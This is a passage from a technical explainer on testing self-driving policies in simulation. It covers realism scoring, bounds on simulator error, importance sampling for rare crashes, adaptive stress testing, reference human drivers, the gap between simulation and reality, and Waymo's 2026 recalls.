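Learned traffic models are an attempt to meet that condition. They are trained on recordings to behave like the people in them, and the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores how closely they do. An entrant receives about one second of a recorded scene with up to 128 road users and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scorer compares these with the recording on nine measures, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. For speed, it sorts the simulated values into a histogram and calculates the share that fall in the same bar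 as the recorded speed. If a tenth do, the likelihood at that moment is 0.1. The final score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, with collisions and road departures counting double.

Even a perfect copy of the recording scored only 0.722 under the 2023 rules, because a real driver's speed varies during a run and so falls into several bars. The scoring has since changed, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable. Under the 2024 rules, the rule-based traffic simulator SUMO scored 0.653, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

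*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares the realism scores of models that learned in different ways. A model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Policies that learned only by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.68, and those that also used a little human data scored 0.725. The model with the highest realism score collided more often than the policies that used some human data, so a single score can hide a weakness in behaviour that a safety test needs.

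The challenge also lets each entrant control the tested car, which a developer testing a policy cannot do. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) took a learned traffic model called TrafficBots V1.5 and made the tested car follow its recorded path while the model moved everyone else. In one scene, the tested car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. When the model controlled both cars, it sent the first one through the junction. With scoring that included the vehicles that most affected the tested car, taking that car out of the model's control lowered the realism score by more than 0.05 in a quarter of about 4,400 scenes. The team's remedy is to make some vehicles follow their recordings during training, so that the model learns to deal with drivers it doesn't control.

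### A simulator is an estimator

A drive's probability is a product of the starting conditions $d_0$, the policy's choices $\pi$ and the world's responses $T$. Importance sampling avoids the unknown $T$ by reweighting drives that really happened. A simulator substitutes a model, $\hat T$, and lets the target policy produce new drives:

$$\hat J_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\tau_i), \qquad \tau_i \sim d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

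*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) describes model-based off-policy evaluation as fitting a model to a fixed set of data and using it to estimate a policy's value. Driving simulators fit that description, although part of $\hat T$ comes from physics rather than the data. In HUGSIM, for instance, the bicycle model moves the tested car, the traffic rules move the others, and the reconstructed scene supplies the images. Kresse's race-car study included two estimators of this kind. The learned model ranked the policies well, but the hand-built simulator ranked them worse than chance.

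The new estimator has no weights, so no single drive can dominate it. If a policy collides in 2 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, however different the policy is from the human driver. But more runs only bring the estimate closer to the policy's value in the simulator. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the estimate will still be wrong after ten million runs, even though its standard error will be very small.

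### From model error to value error

The simulation lemma limits how wrong that answer can be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes in a single step. If the driver behind has a 5 per cent chance of starting to brake in the next tenth of a second, and the simulator makes it 4 per cent, the error in that step is 0.01. Suppose also that the simulator scores each situation correctly and that each step costs between 0 and 1. In Lobel and Parr's statement of the standard result, the error in value is then at most

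$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} \quad\text{with discounting,} \qquad |J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \quad\text{over } H \text{ undiscounted steps.}$$

The per-step error is measured on a scale twice as large, which changes the constants. The horizon is squared for the same reason as in Ross and Bagnell's bound on imitation.

Lobel and Parr also prove a tighter bound, which accounts for the fact that the probability of a simulation going wrong can't exceed 100 per cent. When the only outcomes are crash and no crash, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler bound of $H\varepsilon$ on the error in the crash probability. The table shows all of these bounds for a drive of 80 steps, or eight seconds.

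| Error per step | Standard bound on the error in bad steps, out of 80 | Tighter bound | Bound on the error in crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 8 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 31.6 | 24.8 | 80 percentage points |

If the simulator misplaces one part in a thousand of the probability at each step, a policy that crashes in 2 per cent of simulated runs could crash in anything from 0 to 10 per cent of real ones. Real crash rates are far smaller. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of an injury crash during eight seconds of driving at 25 miles per hour is about 4 in 100 million. To guarantee an estimate of that chance to within half its size, the simulator must misplace no more than about one part in four billion of the probability at each step, and nobody could check a traffic model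 to that accuracy.

The lemma describes the worst case, though. To show that their bound can't be improved, Lobel and Parr construct a world where the agent stays in a good state forever, and a model of it where the agent has a small chance at each step of slipping into a bad state and never leaving. Most errors in a driving simulator do less harm. Some cancel out, and others, such as the wrong colour of a parked car, may have no effect on the drive. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better guarantees have to come from better ways of training simulators, not from cleverer analysis of the same errors.

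Even in the worst case, simulation has one advantage over importance sampling, because the bound on its error grows with the square of the number of steps, while the variance of whole-drive weights grows exponentially.

### What the model adds to the logs

A simulator moves the vehicles and checks whether they overlap, so it can detect a collision even if the logs contain none. With such logs, reweighting and fitted Q evaluation can give every policy a perfect score.

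In the lorry scene, a simulator can use physics to work out much of what the log doesn't show. The car behind is 30 metres back and closing at 5 metres per second. If its driver can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 1.6 metres to lose the extra speed, so it hits the candidate only if the driver doesn't brake for about 5.7 seconds. This calculation needs only the vehicles' speeds and positions and a reasonable figure for braking, so it works even if the log contains no example of anyone pulling out there.

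The developer can then change one thing and run the scene again. If the gap is set to 15 metres, for example, the driver has only 2.7 seconds to react. The developer could also make the lorry slower, the road wet (if the vehicle model includes grip) or the sun low. A road test doesn't allow this control. Simulations can also start from dangerous situations that are rare on the road, as long as the estimate corrects for their rarity.

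A simulator can also run two versions of a policy on the same scenes, which road tests can't do, and this makes the versions easier to compare. Suppose version A collides in 200 of 10,000 simulated scenes and version B in 160. If each version had faced its own random set of scenes, the difference of 40 would be about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence. If both faced the same scenes and 150 of the collisions were in scenes where both collided, then A collided in 50 scenes where B didn't, and B collided in only 10 where A didn't. The difference is still 40, but it is now more than five times its standard error.

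In a simulator, the policy also has to keep driving from wherever its own mistakes put the car. This is how comma.ai's lane-centring tests revealed the weakness of the policy with the lowest error on recordings.

### Where the model has to be right

We can calculate from physics that the candidate is safe unless the other driver fails to react for 5.7 seconds, but how often drivers do that has to come from the traffic model. If the model makes it one driver in 1,000 and the truth is one in 200, the simulator understates the risk of this manoeuvre by a factor of five. The logs are a poor source for this number because they rarely capture a car pulling out in front of an inattentive driver. Montali and colleagues note that Waymo's public dataset has few examples of such extremes. Some entrants in their challenge even designed their traffic models to avoid collisions, which removes the distracted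 drivers who are most important to include in a test.

Coverage therefore matters for simulators too. In the version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), the bound depends on the model's average error over the situations that the tested policy reaches in the simulator. The model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, but checking it against ordinary logs measures its accuracy in the situations the human driver encountered. The version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accounts for this difference with a term for how far the tested policy departs from the one that collected the data.

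Suppose a traffic model has an error of 0.0001 in ordinary driving and 0.05 when someone pulls out in front of a faster car. If human drivers spend one moment in 1,000 in the second situation, the model's average error on their logs is 0.00015, so it looks accurate. For a candidate driving policy that spends one moment in 20 in that situation, the average error is 0.0026, about 17 times as large.

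Learned traffic models can also reproduce hidden confounding from their training logs. At the crossing where the driver relied on eye contact, every recorded pedestrian waited whenever the human drove on. Without a record of gaze, a model trained on those logs may predict that pedestrians wait when a car keeps coming. The candidate then drives on every time, and the simulated pedestrians let it pass. Plain log replay would expose the failure in this case, because half the recorded pedestrians step out and the candidate hits them in the replay.

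Using one model for several jobs may create a related problem. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company's driving software, its simulator and the program that evaluates the driving all derive from the same large model. Waymo presents this as an advantage because an improvement to the shared model benefits all three, but they could also share its errors. If the model predicts cyclists' behavior wrongly, the policy may make a driving mistake, the simulated cyclists may react in a way that hides it, and the evaluation program may fail to flag it. Waymo has a separate system in the car that checks each planned path, and it can also discover such errors through its fleet, which most developers don't have. The company says that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations and reactions its cars meet when they drive themselves on real roads.

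## How can simulation measure events that almost never happen?

In a realistic simulation, crashes are as rare as they are on the road. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs $N$ that a tester needs to estimate a small crash probability $p$ with a relative standard error of $\epsilon$:

$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2}.$$

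If a policy crashes in one run out of a million, estimating its crash rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of that rate takes 100 million runs, which will contain about 100 crashes. If each run lasts eight seconds and camera images are drawn in real time, this would take one machine 25 years. A simulator such as Waymax, which only tracks the positions of objects, could finish in about three days on eight graphics processors. But at Waymo's current rate of about 4 injury crashes per 100 million eight-second stretches of driving, the same precision would take 2.5 billion runs, and they would have to be repeated for every new version of the software.

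Nearly all of that computing simulates uneventful driving. Testers can avoid most of it by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then correcting the results for this change.

### Making danger common, then counting it less

In an invented example, the candidate policy is following another car. In the simulator's traffic model, the car in front brakes hard in one run out of 10,000. The candidate hits it in one out of 100 of those runs and never crashes otherwise, so its crash rate is one in a million runs.

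The tester now makes the lead car brake hard in one run out of ten, which is 1,000 times as often as in real traffic. Crashes become 1,000 times as frequent, and the tester counts each one as a thousandth of a crash to correct for the extra hard braking.

| | Normal traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with hard braking | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Runs with a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
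| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Runs needed for a 10% standard error | 100 million | 100,000 |

In 100,000 runs, the tester sees about 100 crashes. Each counts as a thousandth of a crash, so together they count as 0.1. Dividing by 100,000 runs gives the correct crash rate, one in a million. Seeing 100 crashes at that rate would otherwise take about 100 million runs.

This is importance sampling, the method that failed on driving logs. Let $x$ stand for everything the other road users do in a run, $P(x)$ for its probability in normal traffic and $q(x)$ for its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate from $N$ altered runs is

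$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\; \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered traffic can still produce every crash that normal traffic can. But it can still mislead if the tester has amplified the wrong danger. Suppose the candidate also crashes once in a million runs because low sun hides the lane markings, so its true rate is two in a million. Making the lead car brake more often does not make these crashes more common. There is a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 runs will contain none of them, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate, with a small standard error and nothing to indicate the mistake. If one does occur, it will usually have a weight of 1.11 (0.9999 divided by 0.9), and the estimate will jump to about six times the true rate.

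### Why the weights behave better than on logs

With logged data, the importance weights compare the candidate policy with a human driver whose action probabilities nobody recorded. In a simulator, the tester's own program samples the lead car's behaviour, so the tester knows the probability of that behaviour under both the sampling distribution and the normal traffic model. The candidate policy drives under both, so its action probabilities cancel, and the tester doesn't need to know them or anything else about how the policy works.

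The weights are also smaller in simulation than with recorded data. The tester deliberately makes the important events more common than they are in real driving, so each gets a weight well below 1. In recorded data, the few logged examples get very large weights when a candidate policy routinely does something that human drivers seldom did.

Most importantly, the tester can choose how many decisions to alter. The braking example changes the probability of only one decision, so the weight contains only one ratio that differs from 1. Altering the decisions of five vehicles at each of 80 steps would put 400 such ratios in the weight. If the square of each averaged 1.1, the squared weight would average more than $10^{16}$, and the method would fail as badly as it does on logs.

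The ideal altered traffic would produce only crashes, with different kinds of crash in the same proportions as in normal traffic. Every crash would then have a weight equal to the crash rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the crash rate, so researchers have looked for ways to approximate it.

### Learning which traffic is dangerous

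O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which has four steps:

1. Run a few thousand simulations with the current traffic settings.
2. Pick out the most dangerous runs, such as the worst 1 per cent.
3. Shift the settings to make runs like these more likely, giving more influence to those that are more probable in normal traffic.
4. Repeat until the runs are as dangerous as the events of interest.

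The test used a simulated two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California, with five other vehicles that had learned to drive from recordings of traffic there. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set threshold, and the lowest threshold used was 0.14 seconds. The method learned to box in the tested car and to make the vehicles behind it drive about 20 per cent faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation, depending on the threshold and the policy.

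That gain was modest, and it excluded the runs used to learn the settings. At the 0.14-second threshold, for a policy that used lidar, 100,000 altered runs gave an estimate of 19.8 dangerous runs per million, with a standard error of 8.9. Learning the settings had taken another 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for plain simulation would have reduced the standard error to about 4.5. The method is more efficient than plain simulation for rarer events, or when a tester can reuse the learned settings.

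Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulations, nearly all the traffic behaves normally. At each moment, a formula identifies the vehicle that most endangers the tested car and that vehicle's most harmful possible manoeuvre. A neural network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre, which keeps the number of altered decisions small.

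Training such a network is hard because, most of the time, nothing the other drivers could do would affect the chance of a crash. The method is called "dense" because it discards those moments and trains on the rest. In the two-lane highway test, this removed 99.8 per cent of the time steps.

The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence.

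| Test | Normal traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the 400-metre test, the tested car crashed in 0.32 per cent of the altered runs. Its rate in normal traffic was about 20,000 times lower, at 1.58 crashes per ten million runs. The team checked this rate by simulating 234 million runs in normal traffic, and the weighted results agreed to within the precision of the test. As in the 2018 study, the reduction in computation doesn't account for training, which took 500 processor cores. But the same altered traffic also worked on a second driving program without retraining, and again cut the number of runs by a factor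 of about 1,000, so developers may be able to train once and test several versions.

The two track tests used a real Lincoln saloon among virtual vehicles. The car received their positions by radio, so the tests did not check whether it could detect them. The team also replaced its detailed traffic model with simpler rule-based drivers with some added randomness, to keep the number of laps manageable. The 156 runs therefore measure the crash rate in simplified traffic.

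Feng and colleagues also found that the estimated crash rate was too low when the network trained on runs it had generated itself, because those runs left out crashes the network had not already learned to cause. They corrected this by giving the dangerous manoeuvre a fixed 1 per cent chance when collecting the training runs.

Members of the same group have since turned the method into a proposed independent safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a fixed set of exercises, like those in a driving test, that check basic skills such as following another car. The paper cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to include the exercises, because if most crashes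 begin in ordinary traffic, making other drivers more dangerous will not trigger them, just as hard braking did not trigger the fault with low sun.

### Searching for failures

A developer who wants to fix a policy may need a crash to study more than an estimate of the crash rate. Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains a second program to make the tested car crash. The method began as a test of aircraft collision avoidance systems, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. At each step, the program introduces a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's sudden movement or a sensor error. It receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends without a crash, so it learns to cause crashes with the most probable disturbances it can find.

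*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a commercial planner for self-driving lorries from Torc Robotics. In the simulated scene, a vehicle cuts in front of the lorry while errors distort the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compared AST with plain simulation and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far.

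| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| AST | 300 | 95% | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3% | $0.52 |

Zero collisions in 2,000 plain runs shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the lorry's collision rate in this scene is below about 0.15 per cent. The other two percentages measure how good each program has become at causing collisions, not how often the lorry would normally collide. A policy with one extremely unlikely fault could crash in 95 per cent of AST runs, even though a much worse policy could crash in only 50 per cent.

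To get a crash rate from a search, a tester would have to know how likely the search was to produce each run and weight the crashes accordingly. The search would also need to give every kind of failure a reasonable chance of appearing. AST doesn't, because it returns to whatever has already produced failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that AST tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, and often finds crashes that no driver could have avoided. In the lorry study, AST's collisions also followed a similar pattern and needed much less probable errors than those DiFS found. Warner and colleagues judged that four of the nine DiFS collisions were beyond the lorry's braking ability and five were the planner's fault.

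Those five are what an engineer wants from a search, and AST's repetitive results can help with diagnosis. Warner and colleagues sorted AST's error sequences into three groups and found that errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. When they moved the cut-in point five metres nearer or further away, the trained program still caused a collision every time.

### Fatal crashes as a test set

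Testers can also take dangerous situations from real crashes. The Chandler study mentioned earlier, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), started with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The team excluded cases with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, unusable maps or speed limits above 45 miles per hour, which left 72 crashes. It then simulated Waymo's software in place of 52 drivers who had started a crash and 39 who had to respond to one.

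If the original driver was speeding, a simulated car that replaces theirs and keeps to the limit will reach the junction later and may avoid the crash only because of that delay. When the software took the responding driver's place, the team therefore adjusted the car's timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The simulated Waymo car started far enough away that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other vehicle, which followed its path without trying to avoid a collision. The team simulated each case five times and kept the worst result.

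In the responding role, Waymo's software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without needing to brake hard or swerve. In four crashes it did not avoid, all with a vehicle turning left across its path, the Waymo vehicle hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. The remaining three crashes were unchanged because another vehicle ran into the Waymo vehicle from behind.

These results show that the software can handle situations in which people died, but testing only on human crashes favours any driver who wasn't in them. Suppose human drivers avoid a collision in 99 of 100 sudden left turns, and a policy avoids a collision in 98 of 100, with its failures falling at random. The policy crashes twice as often, yet it will avoid the collision 98 per cent of the time when tested on the one case where the human crashed. Real failures aren't random, since some situations are hard for everyone, so the policy's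 advantage in such a test is smaller than in this example. But the test still leaves out every case in which a person avoided a crash and the software would not have. Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of safety, partly because automated cars may have different kinds of crashes from people.

### A simulated human for comparison

A model of a human driver, run through the same situations, is a fairer comparison than the person who crashed. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Waymo put NIEON in the role of the responding driver in the reconstructed Chandler crashes, leaving out those in which the car was hit from behind. NIEON drives exactly as the tested software does until the danger appears, so the comparison covers only the emergency response.

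In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD, short for Reference Driver, which the company uses to assess how well its software avoids crashes. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models the choice between braking and swerving and can represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids it. ReD needs no human labelling, so it could run on thousands of scenarios.

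*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver predicts that others will follow the rules of the road, and measures how badly its current plan fits its latest predictions. This "surprise" builds up over time, and the driver makes a new plan only when the total passes a threshold, which produces a humanlike delay. In one example, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the simulated driver takes 1.4 seconds to start slowing down.

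The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, then tested it in a third without changing them. It reproduced some human failures as well as successes. In a driving simulator, most people crashed when an oncoming car veered straight towards them, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs. The model matched people less closely when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, typically steering at least half a second later than they did.

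A simulated human used as a benchmark also has settings that affect how often it crashes. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many possible plans, its crash rate in the head-on case fell from 82 to 52 per cent. Software that crashed in 65 per cent of those runs would do better than the original model but worse than the modified one. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine how much these settings matter.

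### How often do people really brake like that?

Importance sampling produces a crash rate, unlike a comparison with a simulated human, but the result depends on how often people behave dangerously in the normal traffic model. If the model makes people's mistakes too rare, the estimate will be too low no matter how many simulations the tester runs, as in plain simulation. The errors multiply when a crash requires two independent mistakes, so if each mistake is three times too rare in the model, the crash is nine times too rare.

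O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is meaningful only if the distribution of normal traffic can be estimated from data. They trained their simulated drivers on recordings but chose some other inputs themselves, such as a hump-shaped distribution of starting speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second. Feng and colleagues are more confident, arguing that their results can represent real-world safety because their normal traffic comes entirely from recorded driving. That holds only if the recordings contain enough dangerous behaviour to show how common it is.

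According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), existing simulations of dangerous traffic often leave out the other driver's emergency response, which makes the collisions unrealistically aggressive. The paper's generator, CrashSim, uses records of real crashes to guide how a simulated driver forms an intention, notices the risk and tries to escape. This should make each simulated crash more realistic, but another source is still needed for how often the original mistake happens.

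*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what share of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous, regardless of how likely each one is, so it needs no data on how often people make mistakes. A developer still needs those data to calculate a crash rate, which is the same calculation with each scenario weighted by its probability.

If the frequency of hard braking is the only uncertain input, the estimate is easy to correct once someone has measured that frequency. The candidate still crashes in one out of 100 hard-braking runs, so the tester only has to multiply that rate by the new frequency. But the frequency has to be measured on real roads, which brings back the original problem of needing a great deal of driving to observe rare events. For a standard error of 10 per cent, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 encounters requires about a million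 recorded encounters, which a large fleet could supply. One that occurs once in ten million requires about a billion.

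## What does reliance on simulation cost?

The reality gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour or score in simulation and on the road. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world hides real faults, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result false confidence. Other simulator errors produce false alarms, and engineers waste time on failures that would never happen on the road.

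Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 scenes in a simulator and on a test track, and the car fails 30 of them on the track. The simulator reproduces 20 of those failures but also reports 40 that don't occur on the track. The two sets of results match in 95 per cent of scenes, which is lower than the 97 per cent that would match if every scene were marked a pass without any simulation. The simulator also misses a third of the real failures, and two-thirds of the failures it reports are false.

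In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a survey of 235 peer-reviewed studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality or tried to reduce it. They divide a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, its physical response to the controls, and the computer and software that drive it. Research has concentrated on sensing, the sole subject of 84 studies, compared with 21 for the car's physical response and 15 for the behaviour of other road users. Only 34 of the 235 studies reported a safety outcome such as a collision rate. Developers most need to know whether a simulator's flaw changes a test result, but the researchers could not establish how many studies had traced that effect.

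### Camera images

Simulation can make a policy look worse than it is. In the Munich street experiment by Jannussi and colleagues, the policy had no trouble driving the street in reality, but with CARLA's own images it left the road twice and crashed once, so a developer who had only CARLA would have rejected it.

Reconstructed images corrected the verdict, and they were 85 per cent closer to the real ones by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. But the real car never left its driving corridor, while the simulated one often did, by half a metre on average, which can be enough to hit a parked car instead of passing it. The error could come from the remaining flaws in the images, from the reconstructed map or from CARLA's model of the vehicle, and three runs at a fixed 20 km/h aren't enough to tell which.

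### The car's response to its controls

The same steering or braking command moves two vehicles differently. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in the distance between the axles, steering ratio, actuator delays and tyre grip among the main reasons.

A car braking from 25 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared stops in 39 metres. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, it needs another 7.5 metres. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 70 metres, including the delay. A simulator that assumes instant brakes and a dry road correctly predicts that the car will stop before an obstacle 100 metres away. If the obstacle is 45 metres away, the simulator still predicts a safe stop, but the brake delay alone would make a real car hit it. Kresse's race cars showed a similar mismatch, as some controllers that had driven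 smoothly in his hand-built simulator weaved on a real track.

Developers can make a policy less sensitive to these errors. Goff and colleagues at comma.ai simulate delayed steering, wind and other effects during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact response. Huang and colleagues convert the policy's outputs into physical commands and calibrate them to the vehicle, which takes about half an hour. Their policy, trained only on simulated data from CARLA, then drove a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, following other cars, avoiding obstacles and obeying stop signs. This shows that a policy trained in simulation can work in a real vehicle, but not how accurately CARLA had predicted the van's failures.

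Huang and colleagues also point out that the two gaps compound. A policy that receives unfamiliar images gives poor commands, and the vehicle responds to them in an unfamiliar way. Testing the images and the vehicle model separately can therefore understate the combined effect of the gaps.

### Other road users

The choice of simulated traffic can greatly change a result. In Waymax, one set of policies collided in 25.2 per cent of runs against replayed traffic and 6.5 per cent against rule-based traffic.

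Learned simulators can also misrepresent how traffic responds to a policy. Goff and colleagues' world model receives a clip from later in the recording as well as the recent past, and generates the frames in between. The later clip makes the whole scene tend towards the recorded ending. In one of their examples, a traffic light turns green because it was green in the later clip. If a policy cut in front of another car, that car would probably still end up near its recorded position, whether or not a real driver could have got there safely. Their other simulator, which warps recorded images, treats the scene as static, so a neighbouring driver never reacts when the policy swerves.

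### Floods and closed lanes

A simulator's crash rate leaves out crashes caused by hazards that nobody put into the simulation. Suppose a simulator correctly estimates that the hazards it includes cause 4 injury crashes per 100 million eight-second stretches of driving, about Waymo's current rate. Suppose one stretch in a million also contains a hazard missing from the simulator, and the car has an injury crash in one in ten of those stretches. The missing hazard adds 10 crashes per 100 million stretches, so the true rate is 14, but simulating more miles would still give a rate of about 4.

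Waymo drives tens of billions of miles in simulation, but in 2026 its cars still showed faults on the road that led to recalls. (A recall of a driverless taxi is usually a software update or a new restriction on where it can drive.) The first recall concerned flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, according to Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo temporarily stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing one.

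The second fault has lasted longer. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began sending out new software on 16 June, and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

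According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused freeway trips nationwide. On 20 November it announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo says these 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

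None of this shows that simulation caused the faults. In the flood filing and the first construction filing, Waymo left the field for the cause blank and did not mention simulation. Waymo may never have simulated such scenes, the cars may have passed in simulation, or the company may have known of the weakness and judged it acceptable. The record does show that Waymo's whole approval process, of which simulation is a large part, let these faults through, and that the June update did not end the closed-lane incidents. Judging whether the update made them rarer would require the freeway mileage before and after it.

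The descriptions of the faults also suggest what a simulator would have needed to catch them. In the flood, the simulation would have needed a rule that counts driving into deep water as a failure, which a scorer that checks only for overlapping vehicles and road departures lacks. More realistic images might not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. In the construction zones, Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. To reproduce the first of these faults, a simulator would need to put the cones and the other hazard in the same scene.

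### Moving released policies to a new car

*Beyond the Benchmark*, a November 2026 study from Toyota's North American research group and the University of North Texas, shows several of these errors at once. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted published driving models to vehicles and streets the models had not trained on. They recorded one ordinary human drive of 13.2 kilometres through a city centre and scored 14 published planners on a held-out part of it, using an extended NAVSIM score that also covers stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic. The human scored 0.913 and the planners scored between 0.646 and 0.782. The most common failure came when a queue began to move and the planner's path ran into the car ahead, which was still stationary. Nine of the planners did this in at least half of the frames in which the car was waiting in a queue.

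The team then trained one of the planners, SimWAM, in several ways and let each version drive in OmniDreams, NVIDIA's world model. The test had 90 four-second events. Half were events that the original planner had failed in open-loop scoring, and the other half were similar scenes that it had passed. Other road users replayed their recorded movements.

| Training | Open-loop score | Events passed | At-fault collisions |
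|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of the new recording | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the open-loop score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in the world model | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with recorded images and simulated motion | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

Of these five versions, the one with the best open-loop score had the most collisions. Zhu and colleagues traced this to the first half-second of each plan, which was on average 0.70 metres per second faster than the car was going. The car follows only that part before planning again from its new, higher speed, so seven plans in a row could add almost 5 metres per second. This fault barely affects the open-loop score, which changed by less than 0.001 when the team made the start of the human driver's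 path 1 metre per second faster. The last two rows differ by only about two events in 90, so their order could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues checked the simulator in two ways. First, they had a car follow the recorded human path, and it passed all 90 events. Then they gave the planner the simulator's version of each recorded image, and its four-second plans ended a median of 15 centimetres from the plans it made with the real images. The planner made the same choice between going and stopping 99 per cent of the time.

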